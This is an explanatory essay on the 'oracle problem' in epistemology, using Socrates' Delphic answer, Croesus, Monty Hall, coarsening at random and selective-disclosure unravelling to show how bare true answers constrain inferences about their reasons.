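# The oracle problem: inferring reasons from true answers that come without explanation

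## What is the problem with an oracle that answers but never explains?

An oracle, as philosophers idealise it, is a source that answers every question truly and never gives its reasons. The oracle problem asks what a person who receives such an answer can work out about the reasons behind it, and when it makes sense to act on the answer without them. People meet weaker versions all the time. A mechanic says the car won't last the winter and goes back under the next one. With a mechanic, the first worry is whether he is right. The idealised oracle removes that worry by stipulation, so that the worry about reasons can be studied alone. (The phrase "oracle problem" also names two unrelated difficulties, one in software testing, about how to tell whether a program's output is correct, and one in blockchains, about getting reliable outside data onto the chain.)

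### Socrates and the Delphic answer

A famous early case comes from the *Apology*, Plato's version of the speech Socrates gave at his trial in Athens in 399 BC (trans. Harold North Fowler, *Plato in Twelve Volumes, Vol. 1*, 1914). Socrates tells the jury that his friend Chaerephon went to Delphi, where the god Apollo answered questions through a priestess, the Pythia, and asked whether anyone was wiser than Socrates. The Pythia replied that no one was, and in Plato's telling she said nothing more.

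The reply baffled Socrates. He was conscious of not being wise "either much or little", and he was also sure that the god could not be lying. That left him with three beliefs that do not fit together:

1. The answer is true.
2. The answer means that Socrates is wise.
3. Socrates is not wise.

Socrates was at a loss for a long time, then went round Athens questioning people with a reputation for wisdom. He hoped to find someone wiser than himself and tell the oracle, "This man is wiser than I, but you said I was wisest." Carvalho (2014), in *Socrates' Refutation of Apollo*, thinks Socrates was testing his own interpretation of the oracle. He could not cross-examine Apollo, but finding a wiser man would have shown that the god meant something else. Carvalho cites the classicist John Burnet for a different view, that Socrates was out to prove the god a liar, and the planned reply to the oracle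 does sound like that. The order of the speech favours Carvalho's reading, since Socrates rules out a lie before he starts looking. Testing the interpretation is also the only sensible procedure for anyone who takes the truth of an answer as given, because an apparent counterexample then counts against the interpretation and not the answer.

Socrates nearly found a counterexample. The politicians thought they knew things they did not know, and the poets could not explain their own poems, but the craftsmen knew many fine things that Socrates didn't, and he admits that "in this way they were wiser than I". On a plain reading of "wiser", that refutes the oracle. Socrates saves the answer by noticing that each craftsman, because he was good at his craft, also thought himself wise about the most important matters, and by deciding that he would rather have neither their skill nor their folly than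 both. "Wiser" then has to mean something like "wiser about what matters most". Forster (2007), in *Socrates' Profession of Ignorance*, similarly argues that the god's message concerns ethics and excludes everyday knowledge like the craftsmen's. The Pythia's reply did not make this distinction, and Socrates added it because the reply would otherwise have been false.

The oracle's reply, "No one is wiser than Socrates", rules out anyone wiser but leaves open how wise Socrates is. It is true if he knows a great deal and the others know somewhat less, and also if he knows next to nothing and the others know no more. Carvalho points out that it would hold even if everyone were exactly as ignorant as Socrates, in which case he would not be the wisest. Yet Socrates at once repeats the reply to himself as "I am the wisest". Carvalho offers an excuse from ordinary speech. If someone asks whether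 any composer handles incidental sounds better than John Cage, and the reply is "no one", the speaker normally means that Cage is the best. That inference is fair when the speaker is a friend trying to be helpful, but much less secure when the source guarantees only that its answers are true.

Socrates eventually interprets the answer to mean that "human wisdom is of little or no value", and that the god merely used his name as an example. Part of this follows logically. If no human being is wiser than Socrates, and Socrates is not wise, then no human being is wise. He could have drawn that conclusion without questioning anyone, but its second premise is his own opinion of himself, not something the Pythia said. The rest of his interpretation (that the wisest person is the one who recognises his own worthlessness in respect of wisdom, and that the god wanted to teach this) goes well beyond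 what the answer establishes, and Socrates himself calls it only "likely". Forster takes Socrates to understand the message as a timeless statement about the human condition, but a round of interviews in one city is weak evidence for that.

*Socrates Was No Fool* (2016), on the classics site Sententiae Antiquae, reprints the Greek of an ancient critic who found it absurd that a god who knows everything would declare a man who admits to knowing nothing the wisest. If knowing nothing is wisdom, the critic argued, then knowing everything must be a defect. This argument depends on a reason that the critic supplied and the Pythia never gave, that Socrates was wisest because of his ignorance. Socrates' own explanation was that he was slightly wiser than the politician because he did not think he knew what he did not know.

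Modern readers don't agree about the message either. Lee's university teaching page, *Interpretations of the Delphic Oracle*, lists "I am the wisest of men" alongside "no person is wise", and adds a feminist reading in which only women are wise, which the English wording "no man is wiser" allows. In the chapter *What Good is Human Wisdom?*, Socrates reaches a more flattering reading, that the oracle affirmed his specifically "human" wisdom. According to Carvalho, the jury kept to the apparent meaning, thought Socrates was only pretending to be ignorant, and convicted him. They all start from the same sentence but infer different reasons for it because they held different beliefs beforehand.

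In its general form, the oracle problem is that you know an answer is true but have to infer what makes it true from the answer, the question, and what you already believed. The question matters more than it may seem. Carvalho wonders how different the implication would have been had Chaerephon asked simply "Is Socrates wise?" The wording of the answer matters too. Croesus, the king of Lydia, lost an empire over a Delphic answer whose wording he did not think through.

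### Three things "the reason" can mean

People who ask for the reason behind an answer may want to know any of three things, and they can have the answer without knowing any of them.

Suppose you ask a neighbour whether the pharmacy on the corner is open, and she says no. Her answer is true because the pharmacy is shut, and the fact that makes an answer true is its **ground**. The pharmacy is shut because the pharmacist's child fell ill this morning. This is the **cause**, which is whatever brought about, or would bring about, the event the answer concerns. The neighbour knows the pharmacy is shut because she walked past and saw the lights off. This is her **basis**, the information and reasoning from which she reached the answer.

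Any one of these can change while the others stay the same. If the pharmacist had gone bankrupt, the shop would still be shut and the neighbour would still have seen a dark window, but you would be wrong to come back tomorrow. If the neighbour had heard the news from the baker, her basis would be different but nothing about the pharmacy would change. Some answers have a ground but no cause. The ground for answering "No" to "Is 91 a prime number?" is that 91 is 7 times 13, and no event brought that about. A schoolchild may give the same answer on the basis of a list of primes, without seeing the factors.

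We usually want to know an ordinary adviser's basis before we accept his answer, because it shows how far to trust him. An oracle needs no such check. You can know that its answer is true without knowing how the oracle reached it, and there may be little to know. According to one scholarly theory about Delphi, which Carvalho mentions in a note, the Pythia settled yes-or-no questions by drawing white and black beans. The theory depends on the accuracy of a rival account of Chaerephon's visit by Xenophon, another follower of Socrates, in which the question was about freedom, justice and temperance. Carvalho notes that at least one leading historian doubts the evidence. But if the theory is right and the god steered the beans, the Pythia's basis was the colour of a bean, while the ground of her answer was a fact about how wise the Athenians and everyone else were. She could have been right every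 time without understanding anything. Plato has Socrates say much the same of prophets and givers of oracles, who "say many fine things, but know none of the things they say".

Decision theorists, who study how to choose under uncertainty, also leave open how an oracle gets its answers. In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow uses "the oracle" for any source of news from the future, such as a time traveller, a crystal ball, an angel or a dream, and writes that the mechanism is unimportant. He does require that the oracle's prophecies are generally accurate, and that the events they concern generally cause them, much as past events cause an ordinary witness's memories. The oracle in the present problem is never wrong, but its answers need not be caused by the events they concern. It may also answer questions about the past, about arithmetic, or about what would have happened, and nothing need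 be known about how it does so.

### Four tools

A **credence** is a degree of belief, written as a number between 0 and 1. If a friend rolls a fair die out of your sight, your credence that it shows a six should be 1/6. When exactly one of several possibilities has to be true, your credences in them must add up to 1.

**Conditioning** is the standard way to change credences when evidence comes in. You rule out every possibility that the evidence excludes, and you scale up the rest so that they again add up to 1, keeping their proportions. Say the oracle tells you, truly, that the number is even. One, three and five drop out. Two, four and six had 1/6 each, which makes 1/2 together, so you divide each by 1/2 and get 1/3. In symbols, where $C$ is your old credence, $H$ the hypothesis and $E$ the evidence:

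$$C(H \mid E) = \frac{C(H \text{ and } E)}{C(E)}$$

**Expected utility** turns credences into advice. A utility is a number for how good an outcome would be for you. To get the expected utility of an act, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by your credence that the act would lead to it, and add up the results. The usual rule is to choose the act with the highest total. Imagine a ticket that costs 3 euros and pays 12 if the die shows a six, and assume that you value each euro equally. Before the oracle speaks the ticket is worth 12 × 1/6 = 2 euros, and you should leave it. After "even" it is worth 12 × 1/3 = 4, and you should buy. You still don't know which number came up, let alone why. (There is a dispute about which credences belong in the sum when your own choice is evidence about the outcome. Gallow separates causal decision theory, which looks at what an act would bring about,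 from evidential decision theory, which looks at how good the news would be that you had done it. With a die already on the table and a ticket that cannot affect it, the two agree.)

The last tool is a way of modelling questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on questions gives Charles Hamblin's semantics, in which the meaning of a question is the set of its possible answers, as a common starting point for formal work. A stricter version treats a question as a **partition**, a division of all the possibilities into cells that do not overlap, with one complete answer per cell. "Which number came up?" divides the rolls of a die into six cells, and "Is it even?" divides the same rolls into two. When the oracle answers, you learn which cell contains the actual world, but not where in the cell it sits. Bare answers therefore leave reasons open, because two possibilities with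 quite different reasons can lie in the same cell, and the oracle gives the same reply in both. The entry treats why-questions as a separate category, and the oracle does not answer those.

### A job offer

For example, you might have a job offer and ask the oracle, "Would I be better off in two years if I took this job than if I stayed?" Before it replies, you think there are four possibilities, with these credences.

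| Possibility | Your credence | True answer |
|---|---|---|
| The new firm fails | 0.10 | No |
| The commute ruins your health | 0.05 | No |
| Staying would bring a better promotion | 0.25 | No |
| None of these | 0.60 | Yes |

The example simplifies by assuming that exactly one of the possibilities holds, though in life the firm could fail and the commute could also ruin your health. It also assumes that there is a fact about how each of the two futures would go, and that the oracle knows it, even though you will live through at most one of them. Gallow's formal treatment is more careful on this second point and allows that an act may have only a certain probability of leading to a given result.

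The rows also differ in kind. If the firm fails or the commute wears you down, something has gone wrong with the new job. In the promotion row, the new job may be good, but the answer is still no because of what you would have had by staying. "None of these" covers every future without the three named obstacles, and doesn't distinguish between being better off through the pay, the colleagues or the shorter hours. The question sorts the rows into just two cells, with "none of these" in the yes cell and the other three rows in the no cell.

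## What does a bare yes or no tell you about the reasons for it?

Suppose the oracle says no, meaning that taking the job would not leave you better off in two years. Conditioning on this answer removes "None of these" from the table and divides the other three credences by their total, 0.40.

| Possibility | Before | After "no" |
|---|---|---|
| The new firm fails | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| The commute ruins your health | 0.05 | 0.125 |
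| Staying would bring a better promotion | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| None of these | 0.60 | 0 |

The "no" has multiplied the probability in every surviving row by 2.5, so the promotion is still five times as likely as the ruinous commute. The answer is evidence for each of the three reasons, because it makes you more confident of each, but it doesn't favour any of them over the others. If the promotion now looks like the explanation, that is because you already thought it the most likely obstacle. Suppose a friend heard the same "no" but distrusted the firm, and had started with 0.30 for its failure and 0.05 for each of the other two reasons. She would end up at 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125, and would tell you with some confidence that the oracle had warned you off a failing company.

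It helps to write the update as a rule about ratios. For two possible reasons $H_1$ and $H_2$, and a message $M$,

$$\frac{C(H_1 \mid M)}{C(H_2 \mid M)} = \frac{C(H_1)}{C(H_2)} \times \frac{C(M \mid H_1)}{C(M \mid H_2)}$$

The last fraction compares how likely you were to hear $M$ if the first reason held with how likely you were to hear it if the second did. The oracle was certain to say "no" whether the firm was going to fail or the commute was going to wear you down, so the fraction is 1 and the old ratio doesn't change. A message raises the probability of one reason relative to another only if the message was more likely under that reason.

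Those likelihoods come from the **answer rule**, which fixes what the adviser says in each possible state of the world. An honest friend inside the firm, who knows the facts and is free to say more than "no", would follow a different rule from the oracle's. If the firm were about to fail, she would be equally likely to tell you so outright or to feel bound to keep quiet and just say "no". In the other two cases she would just say "no". Her bare "no" then leaves weights of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.25, which rescale to about 0.14, 0.14 and 0.71. The probability that the firm is about to fail drops from 0.25 to 0.14 because she didn't mention it. You can't draw that inference from the oracle's silence about its reasons, since the oracle never gives any.

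### Monty Hall

The Monty Hall puzzle, named after a game-show host, is the classic case of people going wrong by ignoring the answer rule. One of three doors has a car behind it and the other two have goats, and you think each door is equally likely to have the car. You pick door 1. Monty, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to show you a goat and offers to let you switch to door 2. When the columnist Marilyn vos Savant wrote in 1990 that you should switch, many readers told her she was wrong. According to Grünwald and Halpern's *Updating Probabilities*, the puzzle reportedly drew more letters than anything else in her column.

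Her critics took into account that door 3 hides a goat, but not that Monty opened it. They ruled out door 3 and gave doors 1 and 2 a probability of 1/2 each, because the two had started out equally likely. But how likely Monty was to open door 3 depends on where the car is. In the standard version, he never opens your door, never reveals the car, and picks at random when both of the other doors hide goats.

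| Car behind | Credence before | Chance that Monty opens door 3 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Door 2 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Door 3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 1/2. Dividing each product by 1/2 gives 1/3 for door 1 and 2/3 for door 2, so switching doubles your chance of winning. Neufeld and Finnestad (2021), in *One game show, two boys, two aces, three prisoners*, print a table like the one vos Savant used. It shows, without any formula, that switching wins in two of the three places the car can be.

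Seeing a goat behind door 3 can support different conclusions, depending on how the host chose that door. Suppose he doesn't know where the car is, opens door 2 or door 3 on a coin toss, and happens to reveal a goat behind door 3. Doors 1 and 2 then have a probability of 1/2 each, because he was equally likely to open door 3 wherever the car was. Vos Savant's critics would be right about this host. The probabilities are also 1/2 each if the host knows where the car is and opens door 3 whenever he can. If he opens door 3 only when he has to, the car must be behind door 2. If a host who knows where the car is would open door 3 with probability $q$ when the car is behind door 1, your credence in door 1 should be $q/(1+q)$.

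Often you won't know $q$, but the decision is still easy, because $q/(1+q)$ is never more than 1/2 and so switching never lowers your chance of winning. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2007) describes always switching as the minimax-optimal strategy, meaning the one with the best guarantee against the least favourable host. Before Monty opened a door, your credence in door 1 was exactly 1/3. If you know only that $q$ lies between 0 and 1, that credence can now be anything from 0 to 1/2, and the range would have been the same if he had opened door 2. Oddly, you can be sure in advance that your credence will become vaguer whichever door he opens. Shafer (2021), in *Comment*, discusses work by Gong and Meng, who treat puzzles of this kind with imprecise probabilities and find that the notion of updating itself becomes problematic.

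### When simple conditioning is right

Grünwald and Halpern contrast two ways of setting up such a problem. The "naive" space lists only the states of the world, such as the three places the car could be, while the "sophisticated" space lists each state together with each message you might get in it. Conditioning in the sophisticated space gives the right answer if you know the necessary probabilities, but it takes more work, so it helps to know when the naive space is enough.

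Statisticians call the condition **coarsening at random**, a name that comes from work on missing data, where a "coarsened" observation places the truth somewhere in a set without saying where. Let $U$ be the set of states in which a message is true. Simple conditioning on $U$ is right exactly when, for any two states $w$ and $w'$ in $U$ that you thought possible,

$$\Pr(\text{you hear } U \mid w) = \Pr(\text{you hear } U \mid w')$$

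This condition requires the likelihood fraction from the job example to equal 1 for every pair of hypotheses that survive the answer. The Monty Hall problem violates it. "The car is not behind door 3" is true whether the car is behind door 1 or door 2, but Monty was twice as likely to reveal this if the car was behind door 2.

Grünwald and Halpern prove that the condition is guaranteed to hold only if no two possible messages can be true in the same state. Exactly one answer to a fixed yes-or-no question is true in any state, so an oracle that always answers the question meets the condition. The figures of 0.25, 0.125 and 0.625 are therefore correct. They would still be correct if you had tossed a coin to choose between this question and another, because Grünwald and Halpern show that the condition also holds when someone chooses the question independently of the truth. It can fail if the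 person choosing the question already knows the answer.

When messages overlap, there may be no way to satisfy the condition. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) gives an example with a fair die. Someone looks at the result and truthfully tells you either that it lies between one and four, or that it lies between three and six. Suppose the speaker tosses a coin to choose when both are true. A one or a two then always produces "one to four", while a three or a four produces it only half the time. If you hear that message, your credences should be 1/3 each for one and two, and 1/6 each for three and four. Simple conditioning would give each of the four numbers 1/4. A different rule for choosing doesn't solve the problem. Simple conditioning is right for "one to four" only if the speaker says it every time he sees a three or a four. He would then say "three to six" only after a five or a six,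 so simple conditioning would be wrong for that message.

Shafer had made the underlying point in 1985 with an example that Neufeld and Finnestad retell. A dealer gives a colleague two cards from a pack containing only the ace and two of hearts and the ace and two of spades, then asks, "Do you have an ace?" A "yes" rules out one of the six possible hands, and the dealer's credence that the colleague holds both aces rises from 1/6 to 1/5. If the question had been "Do you have the ace of hearts?", a "yes" would have left three hands and a credence of 1/3. Shafer then has the colleague answer "yes" to the first question and add, smiling, that he has the ace of hearts. The dealer's new credence depends on how the colleague chooses what to volunteer. If he always mentions the ace of hearts when he has it, the credence should be 1/3. If he names one of his aces at random when he has both, it should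 stay at 1/5. If he prefers to mention the ace of spades, he can't have the ace of spades, and the credence should be 0. Shafer concluded that a problem in probability needs a protocol that sets out in advance what people might say and when, including what they might volunteer. Neufeld and Finnestad extend this to tones and tells.

A related mistake is to reason from a message you haven't received. In another old puzzle, two of three prisoners will be executed, and prisoner A asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die. A thinks that hearing "B" would raise his chance of survival from 1/3 to 1/2, and that hearing "C" would do the same. Since at least one of those answers must be true, he concludes that his chance is 1/2 before the jailer says anything. Mahtani, in *Basic-Know and Super-Know*, shows what is wrong with this using a lottery with four tickets and two randomly drawn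 winners. You hold ticket 1, and your credence that it won is 1/2. If you learned only that ticket 2 had won, your credence should fall to 1/3, and the same goes for ticket 3 or ticket 4. At least one of those three must have won, so by A's reasoning your credence should already be 1/3. But at least one of them must also have lost, so the same reasoning puts your credence at 2/3.

The statements that the argument uses as cases can be true together, so they are not a proper set of cases. Mahtani distinguishes between knowing a proposition and also knowing that it is the one that fits a certain description. Suppose the organiser announces which ticket fits the description "the lowest-numbered winner among tickets 2, 3 and 4". If she announces ticket 2, your credence that your ticket won should fall to 1/3. If she announces ticket 3, you know that ticket 2 lost, so the other winner is either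 your ticket or ticket 4, and your credence should stay at 1/2. If she announces ticket 4, tickets 2 and 3 both lost, so you have certainly won. The three announcements have probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, so your expected credence is still 1/2.

How far you can reason about an oracle's unstated reasons depends on whether those reasons can overlap. The rows of the job table exclude one another by stipulation, so if some credence ought to be the same in each of the three "no" rows, you can adopt it as soon as you hear "no". If two of the obstacles could occur together, you could not safely argue from what you would think on hearing each reason unless you also specified which reason you would hear when both were true.

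### Two children and two coins

Ms Jones has two children, at least one of whom is a boy. What is the probability that both are boys, assuming that boys and girls are equally likely and that the children's sexes are independent? Neufeld and Finnestad compute it for two ways you might learn about the boy. If you learn only that the children are not both girls, three equally likely families remain (boy then girl, girl then boy, two boys), so the answer is 1/3. If you instead meet one of her children at random and it is a boy, the answer is 1/2, because a child met at random is twice as likely to be a boy if she has two boys as if she has one.

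In a later version, the question is whether she has a boy born on a Tuesday, and a "yes" makes the probability of two boys 13/27. There are 196 equally likely combinations of sex and weekday for two children, of which 27 include a Tuesday boy, and 13 of those have two boys. It would repeat the prisoner's mistake to conclude that the probability was 13/27 before anyone mentioned Tuesday, on the grounds that every boy was born on some day. Two brothers can have been born on different days, so the same family can produce a "yes" for two different days.

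In all these cases the cure was to put the answer rule into the calculation. The philosopher Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, thinks the trouble goes deeper and that conditioning itself needs replacing. In his main example Al and Betty each toss a coin, and you come to know that at least one of the two landed heads. Your credence that both did was 1/4 to begin with. Yablo argues that it should now depend on how the news reached you:

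- A curtain closes before the coins land. A sign comes out, as arranged, to say that it's not the case that neither landed heads. Your credence in two heads should be 1/3.
- You see the coin on the left land heads, but you can't tell whose it is, and the coin on the right lands out of sight. That coin still has an even chance of heads, so your credence in two heads should be 1/2.
- You get two glimpses of a coin lying heads up, and you can't tell whether you saw one coin twice or both coins once. If you think these equally likely, your credence should be 3/4. If you give 3/5 to having seen both coins, it should be 4/5.

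In the last case, there is an even chance that you saw both coins rather than the same coin twice. If you saw both, both are heads. If you saw the same coin twice, the other one has an even chance of being heads. So the probability that both are heads is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4.

Conditioning on "at least one landed heads" always gives 1/3, because it preserves the proportions among the ways that statement can be true. But Yablo thinks people often learn something about those proportions when they learn the statement. He calls evidence "inert" if it leaves the proportions alone and "active" if it shifts them. He finds a rule of conditioning only on inert evidence close to empty, since you would already have to know the right credences to tell whether your evidence was inert.

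Under his own rule, active conditioning, you divide your credence among the facts you may have seen in the episode, then average the probabilities they give, weighted by that credence. In the two-glimpses case, you might give 1/4 to having seen only Al's heads, 1/4 to having seen only Betty's, and 1/2 to having seen both. The probability of two heads is 1/2 in each of the first two cases and 1 in the third, so the weighted average is 3/4.

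The orthodox reply is that you never learned just that at least one coin landed heads. You also learned that you read it on a sign, or that you saw the left-hand coin, and you should condition on all of it. Pratt-Hartmann, in *Conditionalization and Total Knowledge*, gives a good reason to think that conditioning always required this. In a standard argument for conditioning, a bookmaker offers bets to someone who updates in any other way. The person finds each bet fair, but together the bets guarantee a loss. To choose these bets, the bookmaker has to know what the person's new credence will be if the evidence is true. In Monty Hall, he can't work that out from the fact that the car isn't behind door 3, because the car could be behind door 1 and Monty could then have opened door 2. The argument therefore supports conditioning on "I have learned that the car is not behind door 3", which gives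 the correct 1/3 for door 1, rather than on the bare fact.

Yablo grants that there is "nothing definitively wrong with" this reply, but objects that it can't guide anyone. A full description of how the news arrived would be enormously complicated, and before the news arrived you would have needed a credence in two heads conditional on that whole description. Once you know which credence is reasonable, you can always write a description that yields it. He compares this with Richard Jeffrey's doubt that any sentence could capture exactly how a cloth looks by candlelight.

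For the coins, this seems too pessimistic. Suppose that before either glimpse your credence that you will see two different coins is 2/3. Two different coins both show heads a quarter of the time, and one coin seen twice shows heads half the time. Seeing heads twice therefore lowers your credence that you saw different coins to 1/2, and your credence that both coins are heads becomes Yablo's 3/4. Ordinary conditioning needed one extra number and no enormous description. But the 2/3 presumably came from what the coins looked like and how long the curtain stayed shut, which Yablo says nobody can spell out beforehand. Grünwald and Halpern, who defend the orthodox approach, similarly grant that a lost soldier who gets an unexpected message from headquarters would almost certainly not have had in mind, before it came, everything headquarters could have said.

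Yablo also holds that two sentences true in exactly the same circumstances can differ as evidence. In an example he borrows from Stephan Krämer, a doctor says that your ankle is "sprained, or sprained and broken", which is logically equivalent to "sprained". If you thought a break had an even chance and was independent of a sprain, conditioning on the content leaves the probability of a break at 1/2. Yablo would raise it to 3/4 if you can't tell whether the doctor detected only the sprain or both injuries. His verdict sounds right, but the answer rule can explain it too. A doctor who has found a sprain and suspects nothing else says "sprained", so the longer sentence is more likely if there is a break. Yablo concedes that a Bayesian could treat the exact words as part of the evidence, though he finds the idea retrograde.

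Like the sign in front of the curtain, an oracle that replies "no" to a fixed question gives no hint about what makes its answer true. In such cases Yablo's rule and ordinary conditioning agree, so none of this changes the figures for the job.

### Advisers who choose what to disclose

A human adviser may be truthful and still want something from you. Suppose a recruiter earns a commission if you take a job. She has a certificate showing the firm's score in an independent staff survey, from one to four stars, and you think the four scores are equally likely. She can show you the certificate or withhold it, but she can't forge it. You are more likely to accept the job if you expect more stars. If she says nothing about the survey, what should you conclude about the score?

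Silence is compatible with every score, so simple conditioning would leave your estimate at the average of 2.5 stars. But we should also consider the recruiter's point of view if everyone estimated this way.

1. If silence leaves you expecting 2.5 stars, a recruiter with three or four stars does better by showing the certificate.
2. Silence then comes only from recruiters with one or two stars, so you should expect 1.5.
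3. If silence leaves you expecting 1.5, a recruiter with two stars does better by showing hers.
4. Only a recruiter with one star has nothing to gain by speaking, so silence means one star.

Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, worked it out for a salesman who can conceal facts about his product but can't misreport them, and Sanford Grossman published a similar argument the same year. The buyer in Milgrom's model adopts "extreme skepticism" and assumes that the salesman withholds information only if it is very unfavourable, so the salesman can do no better than disclose everything. The argument works for any number of scores, because the best member of any silent group is above the group's average and wants to leave it. It also covers vague truths. If the recruiter says that the firm got "at least two stars", a sceptical listener assumes it got exactly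 two.

So an adviser who chooses what to say entirely in her own interest can end up telling you as much as a neutral one. But this conclusion depends on Milgrom's strong assumptions that disclosure costs nothing and that the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back. Suppose first that showing the certificate costs the recruiter the equivalent of 0.6 of a star, perhaps because she has to pay for an official copy. With two stars she would net 1.4 by disclosing, less than the 1.5 she gets by keeping quiet. The unravelling stops there, and silence means one star or two.

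The possibility that she has nothing to show makes a bigger difference. Suppose there is an even chance that the firm never took part in the survey. Suppose also that taking part is unrelated to the firm's quality, and that she can't prove the firm didn't take part. If she is silent, she may have no certificate, in which case you should still expect 2.5 stars, or she may be hiding a one or a two. The average, weighted by how likely each case is, is about 2.17 stars. Recruiters with one or two stars are therefore better off keeping quiet, because you can't tell them apart from recruiters whose firms have no score.

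The argument also depends on the listener thinking it through and knowing which way the adviser leans. Someone who reads nothing into silence keeps his estimate at 2.5 stars, and recruiters with one or two stars have no reason to correct him. If you can't tell whether your adviser wants you to go or to stay, you don't know whether she is withholding bad news or good.

The economist Joel Sobel's distinction between lying and deceiving fits these cases. Lying depends on what a speaker's words mean and whether she believes them, while deceiving depends on what her listener comes to believe. A recruiter who hides a one-star certificate from a trusting applicant deceives him without lying. Her silence doesn't deceive a listener who has worked through the four steps, because he has already concluded that the score is one star. A seller who swears that this is his final price may lie without deceiving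 if the buyer knows he always says so.

By stipulation, the oracle can't lie, but an oracle that could choose which truths to tell could still deceive. Neufeld and Finnestad imagine a mischievous oracle that is asked whether a two-child family has at least one boy. It says yes and adds that the eldest is a boy. Both statements are true. A listener who assumes that the oracle always reports the eldest child's sex will put the chance of two boys at 1/2. If the oracle mentions the eldest only when the youngest is a girl, the chance is zero.

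## How does the wording of the question change what you can infer?

Croesus, who ruled Lydia in the sixth century BC, tested oracles before relying on them. According to the Greek historian Herodotus (*Herodotus, Selections, Part I*), he sent messengers to seven shrines to ask, on the hundredth day after leaving his capital, what the king was doing. On that day he boiled a tortoise and a lamb together in a bronze cauldron with a bronze lid, because he thought nobody could guess he would do this. The Pythia at Delphi replied that she could smell tortoise boiling with lamb, with bronze below and above. Her answer convinced Croesus, and he also came to trust the shrine of Amphiaraus.

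Croesus then asked both shrines whether he should march against the Persians and whether he should take on allies. Both replied that if he marched he would destroy a great empire, and both advised him to find out which Greeks were the most powerful and befriend them. Overjoyed, he went to war with the Persian king Cyrus, who captured him and his capital, so the empire Croesus destroyed was his own. When he sent messengers to Delphi to complain, the Pythia answered that he should have asked whose empire the god meant, and Croesus accepted that the mistake was his.

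The tortoise test showed that Delphi could get a hidden fact right, but not how it would choose between several true things to say, which was what Croesus needed to know. The prophecy was true whether he won or lost, and excluded only a war that left both empires standing. If he had started with credences of 0.6 in victory, 0.2 in defeat and 0.2 in a stalemate, conditioning on the prophecy would give 0.75 for victory and 0.25 for defeat. That leaves victory only three times as likely as defeat, as before. Yet Herodotus has him "completely expecting" to destroy the empire of Cyrus.

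In a commentary on Herodotus, Arieti defends Croesus's interpretation of the oracle. Arieti argues that Croesus could lose the war without allies, so the oracle had no reason to tell him to find some if it meant his own empire would fall. Arieti thinks the two replies together could hardly suggest anything but victory. But this argument, like Socrates' step from "no one is wiser" to "I am the wisest", assumes that the speaker is trying to help. Croesus had also asked about allies himself, so the oracle did not volunteer the advice.

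Croesus consulted Delphi once more, to ask whether his reign would last long. The Pythia told him to flee when a mule became king of the Medes. He was delighted, since he thought no mule would ever be king. But "mule" meant Cyrus, who had a Median mother and a Persian father. Croesus took this prophecy too literally, after reading too much into the one about the empire. We can rule out the second kind of mistake by adding the assumption that the idealised oracle uses words in their ordinary senses.

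### Two questions about the job

"You will destroy a great empire" is compatible with both victory and defeat. An answer to "Whose empire will fall?" would have distinguished them. In the partition theory of questions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof, a complete answer also settles who or what is left out. If only Paul and Nina are coming to dinner, the complete answer to "Who is coming?" is that they are coming and nobody else is. Two questions can both be answered "no" and still divide the possibilities differently.

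In the job offer example, you could have asked the oracle, "Would I be content in the job in two years?" Only the firm's failure or the ruinous commute would make the answer "no", because you might still be content in the new job even if staying would have brought a better promotion.

| Possibility | Credence before | After "no" to "Would I be better off than if I stayed?" | After "no" to "Would I be content in the job?" |
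|---|---|---|---|
| The new firm fails | 0.10 | 0.25 | 2/3 |
| The commute ruins your health | 0.05 | 0.125 | 1/3 |
| Staying would bring a better promotion | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0 |
| None of these | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |

The new wording moves the promotion into the "yes" cell, so the most likely reason for "no" changes from the promotion to the firm's failure. The firm itself hasn't changed, and its failure is still twice as likely as the commute to be the reason. Someone who remembers only that the oracle said no to the job can't tell which column to use.

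A "no" to the question about contentment narrows down the possibilities more than a "no" to the original question does, but a "yes" narrows them down less. After a "yes", the probability that staying would have brought a better promotion is 0.25 divided by 0.85, or about 0.29. You could therefore be content in the new job and still have made the worse choice, which a "yes" to the original question rules out.

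The same words can express two different partitions, as in the Encyclopedia's example, "Does Jones live in Italy, in Spain, or in Germany?" On one reading the answer names a country; on the other it is "yes" or "no", and a "yes" leaves all three countries open. Partitions also fit awkwardly with conditional questions, such as "If Ann is coming, will Bill come as well?" When both are coming, the complete answer could be that they both are, or only that Bill is coming if Ann is. In the second case, the "yes" and "no" answers overlap, because both are true when Ann stays away. This could mislead someone who asks, "If I take the job, will the firm survive?" In elementary logic an "if" sentence counts as true whenever its first half is false. An oracle that used "if" that way could truthfully say "yes" about a firm that was going to fail, provided that you were going to turn the job down.

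Ordinary words can also be misunderstood. Conrad and Schober (2000) concluded from a national survey that respondents may misinterpret some questions often enough to damage the data, and that testing and rewording the questions beforehand doesn't easily fix this. Respondents understood the questions better when interviewers could talk to them more freely, though the interviews took longer. An oracle that only answers can't ask what you mean by "better off," such as whether it includes your marriage.

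### What a question takes for granted

A question **presupposes** a statement if the question has a true answer only when the statement is true. "Was there a quorum at the meeting?" presupposes that the meeting took place. Habgood-Coote (2022) explains in *Commentary on Can a good philosophical contribution be made just by asking* that a presupposition is true in every cell of the question's partition. If the meeting never happened, a person would correct you, but an oracle that can only say "yes" or "no" can't, so you need to know what it does when a presupposition is false.

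Suppose you ask, "Will the firm's new owner keep my department?" You think there is an even chance that someone will buy the firm. A buyer would close your department with probability 0.2, and without a buyer the department is safe. If the oracle stays silent whenever a presupposition fails, "no" means that a buyer will close your department, and silence means that nobody will buy the firm. If the oracle instead says "no" whenever it is false that a new owner will keep the department, "no" covers both the 0.5 chance of no buyer and the 0.1 chance of a buyer who closes the department. The probability that your department is safe after a "no" is then 5/6.

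A question can also contain an unstated comparison. The original job question included the words "than if I stayed". Without them, "Would I be better off in two years?" could mean better off than you are today. Suppose the new job would leave you better off than you are today, but the promotion you'd get by staying would leave you even better off. Under this reading, the true answer in the promotion row changes from "no" to "yes", so the promotion, which was the main reason for a "no" under the original wording, can no longer explain one.

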